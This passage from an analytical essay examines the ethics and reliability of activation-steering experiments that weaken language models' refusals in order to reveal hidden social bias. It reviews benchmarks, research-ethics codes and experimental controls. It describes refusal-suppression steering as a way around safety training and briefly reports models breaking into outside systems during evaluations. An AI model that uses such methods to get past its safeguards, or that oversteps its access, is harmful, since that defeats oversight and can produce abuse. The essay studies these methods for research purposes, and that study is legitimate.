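These percentages may overstate how reliable steering was. The researchers ran each question 20 times with steering and counted it as answered if any run gave a valid answer. If a steered model gave a valid answer in only 14% of runs, independently each time, the chance of at least one valid answer in 20 runs would be 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%, which is roughly the steered Qwen 14B's score. The unsteered models also had repeated attempts, so the gap between the columns is real, but neither column gives the chance that a model answers on a single attempt.

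Three of the models already answered 86% to 92% of the questions without steering, so steering could elicit few additional answers. Yet one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, refused more than half of Kashif and colleagues' questions about social situations. How often a model refuses therefore depends heavily on what the auditor asks.

The strongest evidence for the benchmark comes from comparing Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, which refused about equally often when unsteered, leaving most questions unanswered. When steering weakened refusal, Llama 2 7B chose more evenly than any other Llama model on the researchers' main measure of bias. Qwen 14B showed the most pronounced bias of all ten models, and it picked one body type disproportionately often for most of the negative subjects. If the steered choices reflect the models' own preferences, which the researchers ran controls to check, then counting refusals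 could not have revealed how different those preferences were.

### Demographic-parity difference

The researchers' main measure is the demographic-parity difference, or DPD, which they adapt from Li and colleagues. For a demographic category c and a subject s, it is

DPD(c, s) = max P(g | c, s) − min P(g | c, s)

where P(g | c, s) is the share of valid answers that name group g, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the ten groups in the category. The DPD is 0 if the model chooses every group equally often and 1 if it chooses the same group every time.

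Himelstein and colleagues illustrate their findings with a simpler figure, the fairness deviation, which compares one group's share with an even share. With ten groups, an even share is 10%. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose liberals as the students most likely to be admitted to a prestigious university, with a deviation of 360%, which means it chose them 46% of the time, since (46 − 10) / 10 = 3.6. The figure can sound more extreme than it is, because a group the model always chose would have a deviation of 900%.

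The DPD in this example depends on the other nine groups. If they shared the remaining 54% equally, each would have 6%, and the DPD would be 0.46 − 0.06 = 0.40. If the model never chose one of them and liberals were still the most frequently chosen group, the DPD would be 0.46. The fairness deviation would be 360% in both cases because it is calculated from only one group's share.

The examples use up to 200 answers for each combination of category and subject. Over 200 answers, a model that chose at random would typically have a DPD of about 0.07, far below 0.40. All ten models in the study departed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

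A high DPD still doesn't mean that a preference is strong. A model that rates one group barely above the other nine and always picks its top option would have a DPD of 1, the same as a model that strongly favours that group. An even split is also not always fair. It seems right for a question about nationalities and healthcare fraud, but the benchmark also asks which of ten politicians would make the most effective dictator, and there a model might reasonably favour some names. The researchers suggest that later work could use comparisons other than an even split.

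The university example may also not be a case of silenced bias. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of the benchmark's questions without steering, so simply asking it may have been enough to reveal its preference for liberal students.

The larger gap in the evidence is that neither Lu and Rimsky nor Himelstein and colleagues checked whether the preferences they induced predict the same model's decisions when nobody steers it. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that a model might infer a user's background and respond with a bias the user never notices, but they did not test this. Bai and colleagues did check their own measure, which records how a model pairs words with groups, and found that it predicted the models' decisions better than an existing method based on internal representations did. A similar check on the benchmark could greatly strengthen the diagnostic argument, since a medical test is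 not much use to a doctor if no one has compared its results with the course of the disease.

### A defence that rests on purpose

Himelstein and colleagues defend the ethics of their method in an appendix. They point out that they apply the steering only during evaluation and that it does not permanently change the model's weights. They call it a controlled diagnostic tool and "not a jailbreak or attack", where a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safety training forbids. Yet in their results they call the share of questions answered the "Attack Success Rate". The version of *Silenced Biases* published in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026), keeps that label and leaves out the ethics statement, though it refers readers to the longer version for the appendix.

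"Attack" is a standard term in security research, and a third of these "attacks" concerned neutral activities such as drinking water, so the label is not damning in itself. But it does fit the mechanism, because someone who wanted a model to write hateful text could begin by weakening its refusals in the same way.

None of the three features in the appendix distinguishes a diagnostic test from an attack. A jailbreak prompt is also temporary and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers chose to use the method only for evaluation, but someone else could use it to write abuse with a downloaded model. The researchers add that they studied only models whose internals they could fully inspect, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its internals too. The three features do mean that the experiment left no altered model behind, which is an advantage over fine-tuning a model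 to stop refusing, because someone could copy and share the fine-tuned model.

The appendix also claims that the approach introduces no new security risks. This is a better defence, because the researchers weakened refusal with a method from earlier published work, so declining to use it would not have kept it from anyone. But the defence concerns whether the study added to existing risks, and it would apply equally to someone who used the same method for a worse reason.

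People are right to judge the same method differently depending on its purpose, but a good purpose justifies only what it requires. Lu and Rimsky wanted to test robustness, which gave them a reason to push the model towards stereotypes. That purpose also required them to say how strong a push a robust model should withstand, and they didn't. If they had wanted to know what the model already preferred, the push would have made those preferences hard to separate from its own effects.

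Himelstein and colleagues wanted to measure preferences. This gave them a good reason to steer Qwen 14B, which answered few questions without steering, but much less reason to steer Llama 3.1 8B on the questions it already answered. The measurement also required only the name of a group. Several of the answers they print also give the model's reasons for its choice, which don't affect the DPD and may be the most offensive part.

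What the auditor asks about also matters. An auditor who asks which group is most likely to repay a loan can find a preference that would hurt borrowers without making the model write anything demeaning. Asking which group is most likely to produce a terrorist yields a much uglier answer, which an auditor might need when testing a model that screens travellers for security threats but doesn't need when testing a lending model.

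## The case for allowing such experiments under conditions

If a purpose justifies only what it requires, researchers need a way to decide what it requires. Under the middle position, they may induce harmful output when three conditions hold: no gentler method would answer their question (necessity), the answer is worth the remaining risk (proportion), and they can keep the output and the means of producing it under their control (containment). This position is stricter than the weak reading in one respect, because the weak reading would let researchers generate hateful text for no reason as long as a program deleted it. It is more lenient in another, because it accepts some distress to a consenting labeller when the finding is important enough.

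No research ethics code appears to set these conditions for activation interventions. Defenders derive them from rules for research on patients, computer networks and pathogens, and some of those rules fit better than others.

### What the research codes require

The usual starting point is the Belmont Report (1979), a US national commission's principles for research on human subjects. The commission held that researchers should reduce risks to those necessary for the research objective and should ask whether they need human subjects at all. By the same principles, researchers who steer a model should ask whether their study needs harmful output at all, and produce no more of it than the study needs.

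The commission also considered a view close to the strict reading. The physiologist Claude Bernard had extended the medical maxim "do no harm" to research, holding that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The commission replied that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and that learning it may expose people to risk. Likewise, a developer can't avoid releasing a model with a silenced bias against some job applicants unless someone finds the bias. But the commission was defending exposure to a risk of harm, and anyone who thinks hateful text is a harm in itself will say that the experimenter is certain to cause harm.

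The code of ethics of ACM (2018), the main professional association for computing, requires those responsible to ensure that any intentional harm is ethically justified, and to minimize harm in every case. ACM illustrates this with a fictional company that hosts criminals' servers and ignores every request to remove them. A security team writes a worm, a self-spreading program, to destroy the criminal services. ACM considers this aim consistent with the code, but expects the team to confine the worm to the company's systems, protect innocent customers' data, and use malicious means only after other approaches have failed.

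That example explicitly includes both necessity and containment. It also allows harm as a means to a good end, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. The comparison with an experiment is inexact, however, because the worm would stop attacks that were already hurting people, while an experiment produces knowledge that a developer may not use.

Judging whether an experiment's risks are proportionate to its benefits requires estimating both. The Belmont commission asked researchers to distinguish two meanings of "small risk": that harm is unlikely, or that it would be minor. In steering research, a list of multiple-choice answers and a vector that produces hateful text might be equally likely to leak, but the vector could do far more damage. NeurIPS's code of ethics also supports counting both harms from the research process and the wider effects of the results.

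*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which adapts the Belmont principles to research on information technology, adds that researchers should weigh the benefits to society, not to themselves, so a publication doesn't count as a benefit. Like the Belmont Report, it also includes a principle of justice, under which the people who bear the burdens of research should share in its benefits. If a study makes a model demean a religious minority, members of that minority should have something to gain from the result.

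The same report offers the clearest precedent for containment. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues describe a researcher who must run live malicious software to see how criminals control it. Even with several layers of protection, the software might escape and infect other people's computers. They want this risk weighed against the infections that users meet every day and the value of understanding the software, and don't conclude that the researcher must stop. They also expect researchers to plan for failure, for example by listing whom to notify, and to destroy risky records after a reasonable retention period. Researchers who induce harmful text would likewise keep it in a secured log and set a date for deleting it.

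### How far the comparison with pathogens goes

Life-science policy also requires review before the work begins. Under the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use biological research, scientists and their institutions identify experiments whose results others could misuse, weigh the risks against the benefits and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. For work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, reviewers also ask whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, so it shows how such a review can work but may not match the rules now in force.

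A pathogen released in a single accident can spread without anyone's help, whereas a leaked page of hateful text harms the people who read it but reaches more of them only if someone passes it on. A single induced output is therefore much less dangerous than a sample of a virus, and it would be unreasonable to require high-security laboratory precautions for every steering experiment.

Files are easier to copy than pathogens. Growing a virus takes equipment and skill, whereas a steering vector for a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation can fit into about eight kilobytes. Anyone can copy it perfectly with almost no effort, and no one can recall the copies. It also works immediately for anyone who has downloaded the same model. In experiments that produce text, researchers should therefore worry less about laboratory accidents and more about what they save and share. The most relevant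 life-science policies are those on knowledge that others could misuse.

The comparison with pathogens is closer when the model can act. A steered model that can only produce text cannot reach anyone until a person or program delivers the text. If it can also send messages or run code on a connected computer, its outputs may have effects before the researcher has seen them. Researchers also cannot assume that an ordinary test environment will contain the model, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during evaluations.

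### Benefits beyond auditing

Besides exposing a hidden bias, defenders can also cite the benefit of preventing a model from acquiring a bad trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes persona vectors, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. To compute it, an automated procedure starts from a plain-language description of the trait and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses.

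Besides subtracting the vector from a finished model, a developer can add it during fine-tuning, steering the model towards the trait to stop the model from learning it. Suppose the training examples would normally move the activations three units in the direction of sycophancy. If the developer adds those three units, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights in that direction. Little of the trait should remain when the developer removes the vector after training. The two effects won't cancel out so exactly in real training, and the method's value depends on how much of the trait it prevents and how it affects the model's other abilities.

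Adding the vector during ordinary fine-tuning need not make the model write anything, because the model is trained to predict text that someone has already written. The induced output comes earlier, when researchers look for the layer at which the vector steers most strongly. To find it, they normally have to steer the model towards the trait and examine the results. A strict ban on inducing bad behaviour would therefore obstruct a method intended to reduce it.

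Steering can also produce the bad responses needed to train detectors, the programs that flag such responses before or after they reach a user. These examples become scarcer as models become safer. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steered responses could replace original bad responses. They steered OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model, towards four kinds of bad response and trained detectors on the results, using the same acceptable responses for contrast each time. They compared these detectors with others trained on the original bad responses or on responses obtained by prompting the same model.

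Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad response as worse than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed would score 0.5.

| Kind of bad response | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness to a supplied text | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
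| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered examples beat the prompted ones on three of the four behaviors, but the comparison was unfair, because each steered score is the best of 28 versions while each prompted score comes from a single training run. This hardly matters for unfaithfulness, where 19 of the 28 versions beat prompting. Eight did so for sycophancy and only two for hallucination, where the margins were so small that they may be due to chance. Across all the tests, including some further ones on unfaithfulness, steered examples beat prompted ones in 41 of 136 cases. The original examples did best throughout.

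For toxicity, no steered version beat prompting. The study therefore gives a reason to induce flattering or unfaithful answers, but very little reason to induce abusive ones, which are the main subject of the ethical dispute. Another model or steering method might do better. But someone who cites detector training to justify producing hateful text would need evidence that doing so helps, and this study's toxicity results suggest that it doesn't.

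Deshpande and colleagues also argue that their results suggest misuse is harder than people assume, since steering worked well only within a narrow range of settings. This is not very reassuring, because the range is narrow only when the outputs must be varied as well as coherent and harmful, as useful training data must be. Someone who wants to harass one person doesn't need variety, just a single coherent paragraph.

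Some intervention research needs no harmful content. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report numbers from their own processing, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values. But when the researchers replaced a value, the reports often failed to reflect the change, so the models must have been inferring the number from something else. Training that included such replacements made the reports much more faithful.

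Only an intervention could have exposed that failure, because the reports looked accurate under observation alone, and a neutral number was enough to expose it. The study supports interventions in general, but it also shows that an experiment can require an intervention without requiring harmful output, so researchers have to justify each separately.

### A hiring study

A team might want to know whether a chat model favours job applicants of one religion. The question matters if employers use the model to sort applications or are likely to. The team would first ask the model to choose between applicants, since newer models often answer such requests. If it answers, the team has its data and no reason to manipulate the model's internals. But the model might refuse whenever an application mentions religion.

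The team should then try a read-only probe. Using applications that don't mention religion, it could train the probe to predict from the model's activations whether the model would interview each applicant. It could then apply the probe to pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. If the predictions change with religion, the model may be treating religion as relevant, and the team has learned this without inducing any output.

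The probe may not be conclusive, since a direction that separates two kinds of case may have little influence on what a model does, as in *AmbiSteer*. A change in the predictions would suggest unfairness, while no change would be weak evidence of fairness. The team can claim that it needs an intervention only after this step.

Even then, researchers can weaken the model's refusal and ask it to choose applicant A or applicant B with a single letter, so it doesn't need to write about religion. They can even read the probabilities of the two letters from its next-token prediction, without having it write anything. Free text would add only the model's reasons, which the question doesn't require.

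The content can also be mild. The team can ask the model whom to interview for an accounting job and avoid negative descriptions like those in the Silenced Bias Benchmark. A model that is fair about interviews could still be prejudiced about, say, theft, but the team would have to justify testing for that separately.

Researchers should use the weakest intervention that can answer their question. They could raise its strength in small steps and stop once the model gives a valid answer to, say, nine questions in ten. They should also set a maximum in advance and accept a refusal at that strength as the result. Weaker steering reduces the risk and may also give better results. In one series of Deshpande and colleagues' tests on unfaithfulness, the detector's score fell from 0.693 at the weakest setting to 0.569 at the strongest, which was worse than prompting.

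Containment is easy in this study. The team runs the model on a computer without a network connection and gives it no tools for sending messages or running code. A program records the letters and discards everything else. If the program needs checking, two named people who have agreed to the task can inspect a small sample and stop whenever they like. The team keeps the vector in the same restricted place as the records.

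The last part of the plan is a stopping rule. Let p be the share of comparisons in which a model with a real preference would choose the favoured religion. If the model had no preference, the share would be 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. If it wants to detect a preference of 60 to 40, n is about 194. For 55 to 45 it is about 780. The comparisons must use different applications, because repeating the same one many times mostly measures the model's reaction to that application. The team should also present each pair in both orders, to cancel out any habit of choosing applicant A.

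The team stops when it reaches the planned number, whatever the result. If it continued until it found a significant difference, it would eventually find one by chance, and would have induced more output to reach a less reliable conclusion. It should also decide beforehand which religions to compare, since five religions make ten pairs and each extra pair adds another chance of a false positive. The plan should end the experiment early if the model starts producing abusive text instead of letters.

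This study never needs hateful text. Designing studies this way removes much of the dispute between the strict reading and the middle position, although a defender of the strict reading could still object to making the model discriminate at all. The dispute remains for a smaller group of studies whose subject is the harmful text itself, such as one that measures how easily someone could turn a model into a source of abuse. Researchers have fewer gentler options in these studies, so the case for allowing them depends more on proportion.

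### Who decides what is necessary

The researchers who want to run an experiment also declare it necessary, and they can make almost any experiment necessary by asking a narrow enough question. For example, the only way to find out whether a steered model will write hateful text about a certain group is to make it write that text. Researchers also have something to gain from declaring an experiment necessary. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, point to the pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, and acknowledge that ethical considerations can conflict with these incentives.

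The work on silenced bias gives this objection some support. Himelstein and colleagues steered even the models that already answered most of their questions, and a reviewer might have limited them to the questions those models had refused. Deshpande and colleagues' 28 toxicity detectors each used 1,500 steered responses, or 42,000 in total, and none beat prompting. The researchers had a reason to continue, because they were studying which settings make good training data, and failures help show that. But an outsider might reasonably have asked whether half as many responses would have been enough.

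The codes offer only a partial answer. ACM's rule on intentional harm requires those responsible to ensure that the harm is justified, but not to convince anyone else. Under a separate principle, computing professionals should seek review from peers and stakeholders "whenever appropriate", which leaves them to decide when that is. *The Menlo Report* sets the more objective standard of what a reasonable researcher would do, but acknowledges that the community is still working out its norms.

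A better safeguard is to let other people check the claim that an intervention is necessary. Before starting, the team in the hiring study could write down the question, the gentler methods it will try, and the result that would make it proceed to an intervention. Someone with no stake in the publication would then have to approve each increase in severity. That person should also be free to say that the question isn't worth asking, since this is the only protection against a question framed to require hateful text. These steps still rely on the researchers' judgement, but they make bad judgement easier to spot.

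It is unclear who would count as a human subject in these experiments. US regulations on ethical review define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A language model is not a living individual, so a study that only steers a model will usually fall outside the regulations, however vile the text it produces. Even people who label the outputs may not count as subjects if the researchers are collecting information about the text and not about the labelers.

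Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues proposed closing this kind of gap by asking whether an activity has "human-harming potential", whether or not it has human subjects. Under that test, an experiment that produces a vector for hateful text would deserve review, and the hiring study might need only a brief look. But they don't recommend any particular means of enforcement, and they warn that boards with little computing expertise may wrongly treat risky projects as exempt. ACM raises a similar concern in another fictional case, where board members may not understand that releasing a research tool would in effect release the private data it links together.

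Sending every steering experiment to a medical review board would delay research without adding much protection. A small panel within a laboratory or university would be more useful, with one member who understands interventions and another from outside the field, ideally from a group that the outputs might describe. Conferences can also ask whether an experiment was necessary, but they see a paper only after the researchers have induced the text, so they can mainly discourage later unnecessary experiments.

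None of these arrangements can restrain a person who works alone with a downloaded model. That seriously weakens the conditions as a way of preventing misuse, but it doesn't favour the strict reading, because nobody could enforce a ban on that person either. In practice, the choice is about researchers who are willing to follow a norm. The conditions would let them run some studies that a ban would prevent, but they are also easier to bend than a ban. How much that drawback matters depends partly on whether the induced outputs are good evidence, since an experiment that can't answer its research question is unnecessary.

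## Whether an induced output reveals a bias or creates one

If an intervention creates the bias that a researcher records, the researcher has made a model write something harmful and learned only that interventions can do this. Neither a diagnostic purpose nor careful conditions could then justify the output. Both defences therefore depend on the factual claim that the output reflects something that was in the model before the intervention.

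A bias study needs a case in which its method should find nothing and a case in which it should find something, as an allergy test does. Some people's skin swells wherever a needle scratches it, so an allergist who tests for a pollen allergy also pricks the skin with salt water. If the salt water raises a lump too, the lump from the pollen is weak evidence of an allergy. The allergist also uses histamine, which should raise a lump on almost anyone. A patient who doesn't react to histamine might be allergic to pollen and still not react to it in the test.

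### Three claims about bias

Calling a model biased may mean that it represents a stereotype, that it prefers one group when forced to choose, or that it discriminates in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and "actually lying in the real world".

The claims that a model represents a stereotype, that it favors the stereotype when forced to choose, and that it discriminates in ordinary use each need their own evidence. A model represents a stereotype if its activations distinguish stereotyped sentences from others, which can be true even of a fair model. A forced choice is stronger evidence of bias, but it can still mislead. An employer who had to guess which of two strangers had been to prison might go by their clothes, yet ignore clothes when hiring. Only the third claim is about what happens to job applicants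 and borrowers, because it concerns the model as people use it, without steering.

Silenced bias is the preference a model shows when it is forced to choose an answer instead of refusing. Himelstein and colleagues also looked for evidence that the model represents this preference while it is still refusing. They took questions that Llama 2 7B had refused, attached either an answer the steered model had favoured or one it hadn't, and recorded the activations without steering. The activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters, which the researchers interpret as discriminatory associations inside the model.

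But the two kinds of answer also contain different words. If the model repeatedly favoured the same group, the clusters may only separate that group's name from the others. The separation was greatest in the first layer, where a model has done little more than encode the words, which fits this simpler explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, proposes checking an analysis by repeating it on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. If a random network also separated the favoured answers from the rest, the clusters would not be evidence of prejudice.

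### The controls in the Silenced Bias Benchmark

Himelstein and colleagues also ran controls on the steering itself, starting with the prompts they had used to compute the steering direction. They had Llama 3.1 8B classify a sample of these prompts, and it flagged none for social bias or content about identity. The prompts are therefore unlikely to have biased the direction toward a particular group.

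A direction can affect a model's choice between groups even if none of the examples used to find it mentions a group. Lu and Rimsky found that their vectors for gender, race and religious bias all pointed partly away from refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. Weakening refusal in that model may therefore move its activations somewhat towards stereotyped answers. The effect was probably small, because weakening refusal alone produced only generic answers about people's jobs.

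The next control tested whether the results depended on one particular direction. Himelstein and colleagues computed ten versions, each from a random half of the same 256 harmful prompts, and compared the answers that each pair of versions produced. They used the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of answers A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of answers in both sets divided by the number in either. The lowest value for any model was 0.75. By contrast, two runs of a published jailbreak attack produced clearly different patterns of bias, although they got answers about equally often. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks add biases of their own and that steering does not.

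Their conclusion about jailbreaks is reasonable, but their conclusion about steering is too strong. Two random halves of the same 256 prompts have 64 prompts in common on average, so the ten directions were likely to be similar. Repeating a measurement also doesn't reveal an error that is the same each time, as with a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. And if the sets list only distinct answers, the similarity ignores how often each answer occurs. One direction could make a model choose group A nine times and group B once, another could do the reverse, and the similarity of their sets would still be 1.

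The researchers also ran the BBQ bias test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without steering. Its scores, where higher means more bias, hardly changed. The score for race went from −1.15 to −0.48, and the score for physical appearance from 15.51 to 15.13. However, steering also barely changed how often the model declined to choose an answer, from 73% to 69% of the ambiguous questions. The similar bias scores therefore don't show that steering would leave bias unchanged if it had a larger effect on how often the model chose an answer.

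When Himelstein and colleagues removed the option to decline, the unsteered model still refused 69% of the time and the steered model 37%, and the steered model's answers were more biased than before. They believe that this exposed deeper biases, but we would expect the same result if steering had created them. The scores were stable in the test where steering had little effect and changed in the test where it had a large effect. Qwen 14B would have been a better subject than Llama 3.1 8B because it answered few of the benchmark's questions without steering, while Llama answered most of them.

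The benchmark also contains something close to a negative control, because two of its categories consist of labels such as "Person A" and invented words, which nobody has a social prejudice about. Yet the researchers report statistically significant departures from an even split in every distribution they tested. In one example with a neutral subject, Qwen 2.5 7B chose white people 83% of the time as the group most likely to sleep at night. That looks more like a default answer than a stereotype about sleep.

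Some of the measured bias about race or religion may come from the same kind of default. Researchers could check by comparing each category's score with the score for "Person A", and the model's choices for positive subjects with its choices for negative ones. If a model names the same group as both the best employees and the most likely fraudsters, it probably defaults to that group regardless of the subject. Prejudice is a better explanation if the model names the group only for fraud.

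### Forced choices and missing answers

The benchmark's questions require the model to name one of ten groups and don't offer "none of them" as an option, so a model with no real preference must still choose a group. When Vohra and Ravikiran let newer models rank candidates who differed only in name, the models tied them every time. If the test had forced a choice, any slight habit in how the models broke those ties would have looked like discrimination.

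The benchmark also counts a question as answered if any one of 20 steered runs gives a valid answer. This makes steering look more reliable than it is and hides a possible source of false bias. Suppose a model is equally inclined to name group A and group B, but even with steering it refuses 90% of the time when it would have named A and 60% of the time when it would have named B. Out of 200 runs, it would name A 10 times and B 40 times, so B would make up 80% of the valid answers even though the model had no preference. Researchers could detect this problem by reporting the share of individual runs that produced an answer and by checking whether the apparent preference persists in models that rarely refuse.

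The format of the answers can also matter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested vectors computed from pairs of answers, as in Panickssery and colleagues' method, and compared their effects with those of random vectors of the same size. On a standardized scale, the average effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels, about zero with the labels reversed, and 5.49 when the model answered directly. One explanation is that the vectors push the model towards a particular letter as well as a particular meaning, and the two effects cancel out when the letters are reversed.

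This concern applies to Lu and Rimsky's vectors, which they also built from questions with answers A and B. It applies less to the Silenced Bias Benchmark, whose steering direction doesn't come from lettered answers. Researchers who record a model's choice as a single letter should swap the letters and check that the preference stays with the group rather than the letter.

### When the intervention supplies the content

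Lu and Rimsky's unsteered model already gave stereotyped answers about gender. But they got biased text about race and religion only when they added a bias vector, so the vector probably supplied much of that bias. In their most informative control, they only weakened refusal and found no hidden stereotype in the sentences they tried. Himelstein and colleagues also found that the same model was among the more even-handed, although completing a sentence about a job is an easier test than choosing a group.

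The race vector also produced stereotypes about religion. This may reflect a real connection between the model's racial and religious prejudices, or the vector may have pushed the model towards offensive text in general. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison vector for something unpleasant but unrelated to social groups.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tests such effects on a larger scale. The researchers strengthened and weakened 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. They measured the results on BBQ, on questions about abortion and immigration, and on two tests of knowledge. Scores on the knowledge tests held up reasonably well for steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Surprisingly, the range was about the same for all 29 features.

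Durmus and colleagues (2024) report in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* that Claude, steered at a factor of 12, responded to an unfinished sentence about a nurse by discussing the shortage of men in elementary teaching. If the two studies' scales are comparable, the clamp in the hatred experiment was even stronger. That supports Templeton and colleagues' caution that the hateful text from their experiment doesn't show how the model normally writes.

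Steering had unexpected effects even within the usable range. As Anthropic raised a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5, the model's gender-bias score increased by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. A researcher who saw only the ageist answers might have reported a hidden prejudice about age, even though the steered feature concerned gender.

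Such side effects may reflect an association already in the model rather than one created by steering. Durmus and colleagues found similar effects with ordinary prompts. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to answer as someone who generally supported abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when told to answer as someone who generally opposed abortion. These opinions often go together in people, so the model may have learned the connection from their writing. Even so, off-target effects make it harder to say which bias the experiment has found.

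Another difficulty is that the researchers had named the features after the texts that activated them, and those texts don't necessarily predict what a feature does to the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that an automatic system had labelled "references to coffee" but that also responded to the word "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "hatred" could be mislabelled in the same way, and the researcher would find out only by testing it on other subjects.

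Ronge and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's range shows which steering strengths leave general ability intact, not those at which a feature has its intended effect. A feature with no effect would pass the knowledge tests at every strength. In a bias study, passing them rules out that the model has broken down, but it doesn't show that the bias was there before steering.

### Activations that no input produces

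Anthropic acknowledges that steering may put a model into extreme or "ungrammatical" internal states that would not arise from normal processing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how such states can produce misleading results. They measured three common kinds of intervention, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this shift is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. It is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

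In one of their examples, an activation has four numbers and a small network sorts inputs into two classes. The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes, calculated in the same way as a steering vector, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of three units in the next layer computes

u = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

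which is 0 for all four natural activations. Adding the vector to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u = 0.5. The network now chooses class A. The other two units remain at 0, so the change comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates.

If class A stood for biased answers, the vector would have produced a biased answer by a different route than the network normally uses, but a researcher could easily conclude that it had triggered the normal one. In its model of steering, *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the related assumption that stronger interventions tend to move activations further from their natural range, and that the rest of the network then processes them less reliably.

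In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, leaving the models' behaviour on the test prompts unchanged, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways. One natural safeguard, distrusting any intervention that moves an activation far from its normal range, failed on a task about gendered pronouns. Two common measures of that distance did worse than guessing in every model, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where guessing would score 0.5.

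Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the network. They restricted later units to the values those units take in natural runs and measured how much of the model's decision remained. The test identified the misleading successes well, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

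Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in models they hadn't altered. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when they searched for directions that avoided the model's usual way of solving it. Bias studies don't normally search this way. Hidden pathways are therefore a reason to check a result, but there is little evidence so far that they explain most steering results. Liu and Chen's check can't rule out the subtler kind of hidden pathway, though.

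### How much a biased output should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate what an induced output is worth as evidence. Let B mean that a model has the bias in question and O that steering produces biased output. Then

P(B | O) = P(O | B) P(B) / [P(O | B) P(B) + P(O | not B) P(not B)]

Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being biased. Steering produces biased output in 90% of biased models, but also in 60% of unbiased ones. Seeing biased output, whatever it looks like, should then raise the auditor's estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

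If better controls cut the 60% to 10%, the probability that the model is biased, given the same output, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The output and the harm are the same in both studies, but the second raises the probability four times as much. If steering also produced biased output in 90% of unbiased models, the probability would remain at 0.5, and the experiment would provide no evidence about whether the model is biased.

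Collecting more outputs from the same intervention can't make up for missing controls. Each biased output in the first study is 1.5 times as likely from a biased model as from an unbiased one. If ten such outputs were independent, they would multiply the odds that the model is biased by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to 98%. But if steering distorts an unbiased model's first answer, it will probably distort the other nine in the same way. Generating the tenth output would then produce more harmful text but almost no new evidence.

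The result also depends on the starting probability. Recent audits have found small or undetectable biases in newer models, so an auditor might start with a 0.1 probability that the model is biased. Biased output would then raise it to only about 0.14 in the first study and 0.5 in the second. All these figures are illustrative, since no one seems to know how often steering produces biased output in an unbiased model.

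### Controls to run before inducing harmful output

Researchers could estimate that rate without any hateful text by giving a model a harmless preference. They could fine-tune one copy of a model to favour job applicants who play chess and another to be indifferent to hobbies, then train both to refuse questions that compare applicants by hobby. A sound intervention should recover the preference from the first copy and find none in the second. If an intervention fails this test, researchers have no reason to try it on religion or race. An intervention that passes might still fail on race, but the test would provide both a positive and a negative control while raising almost no ethical concerns.

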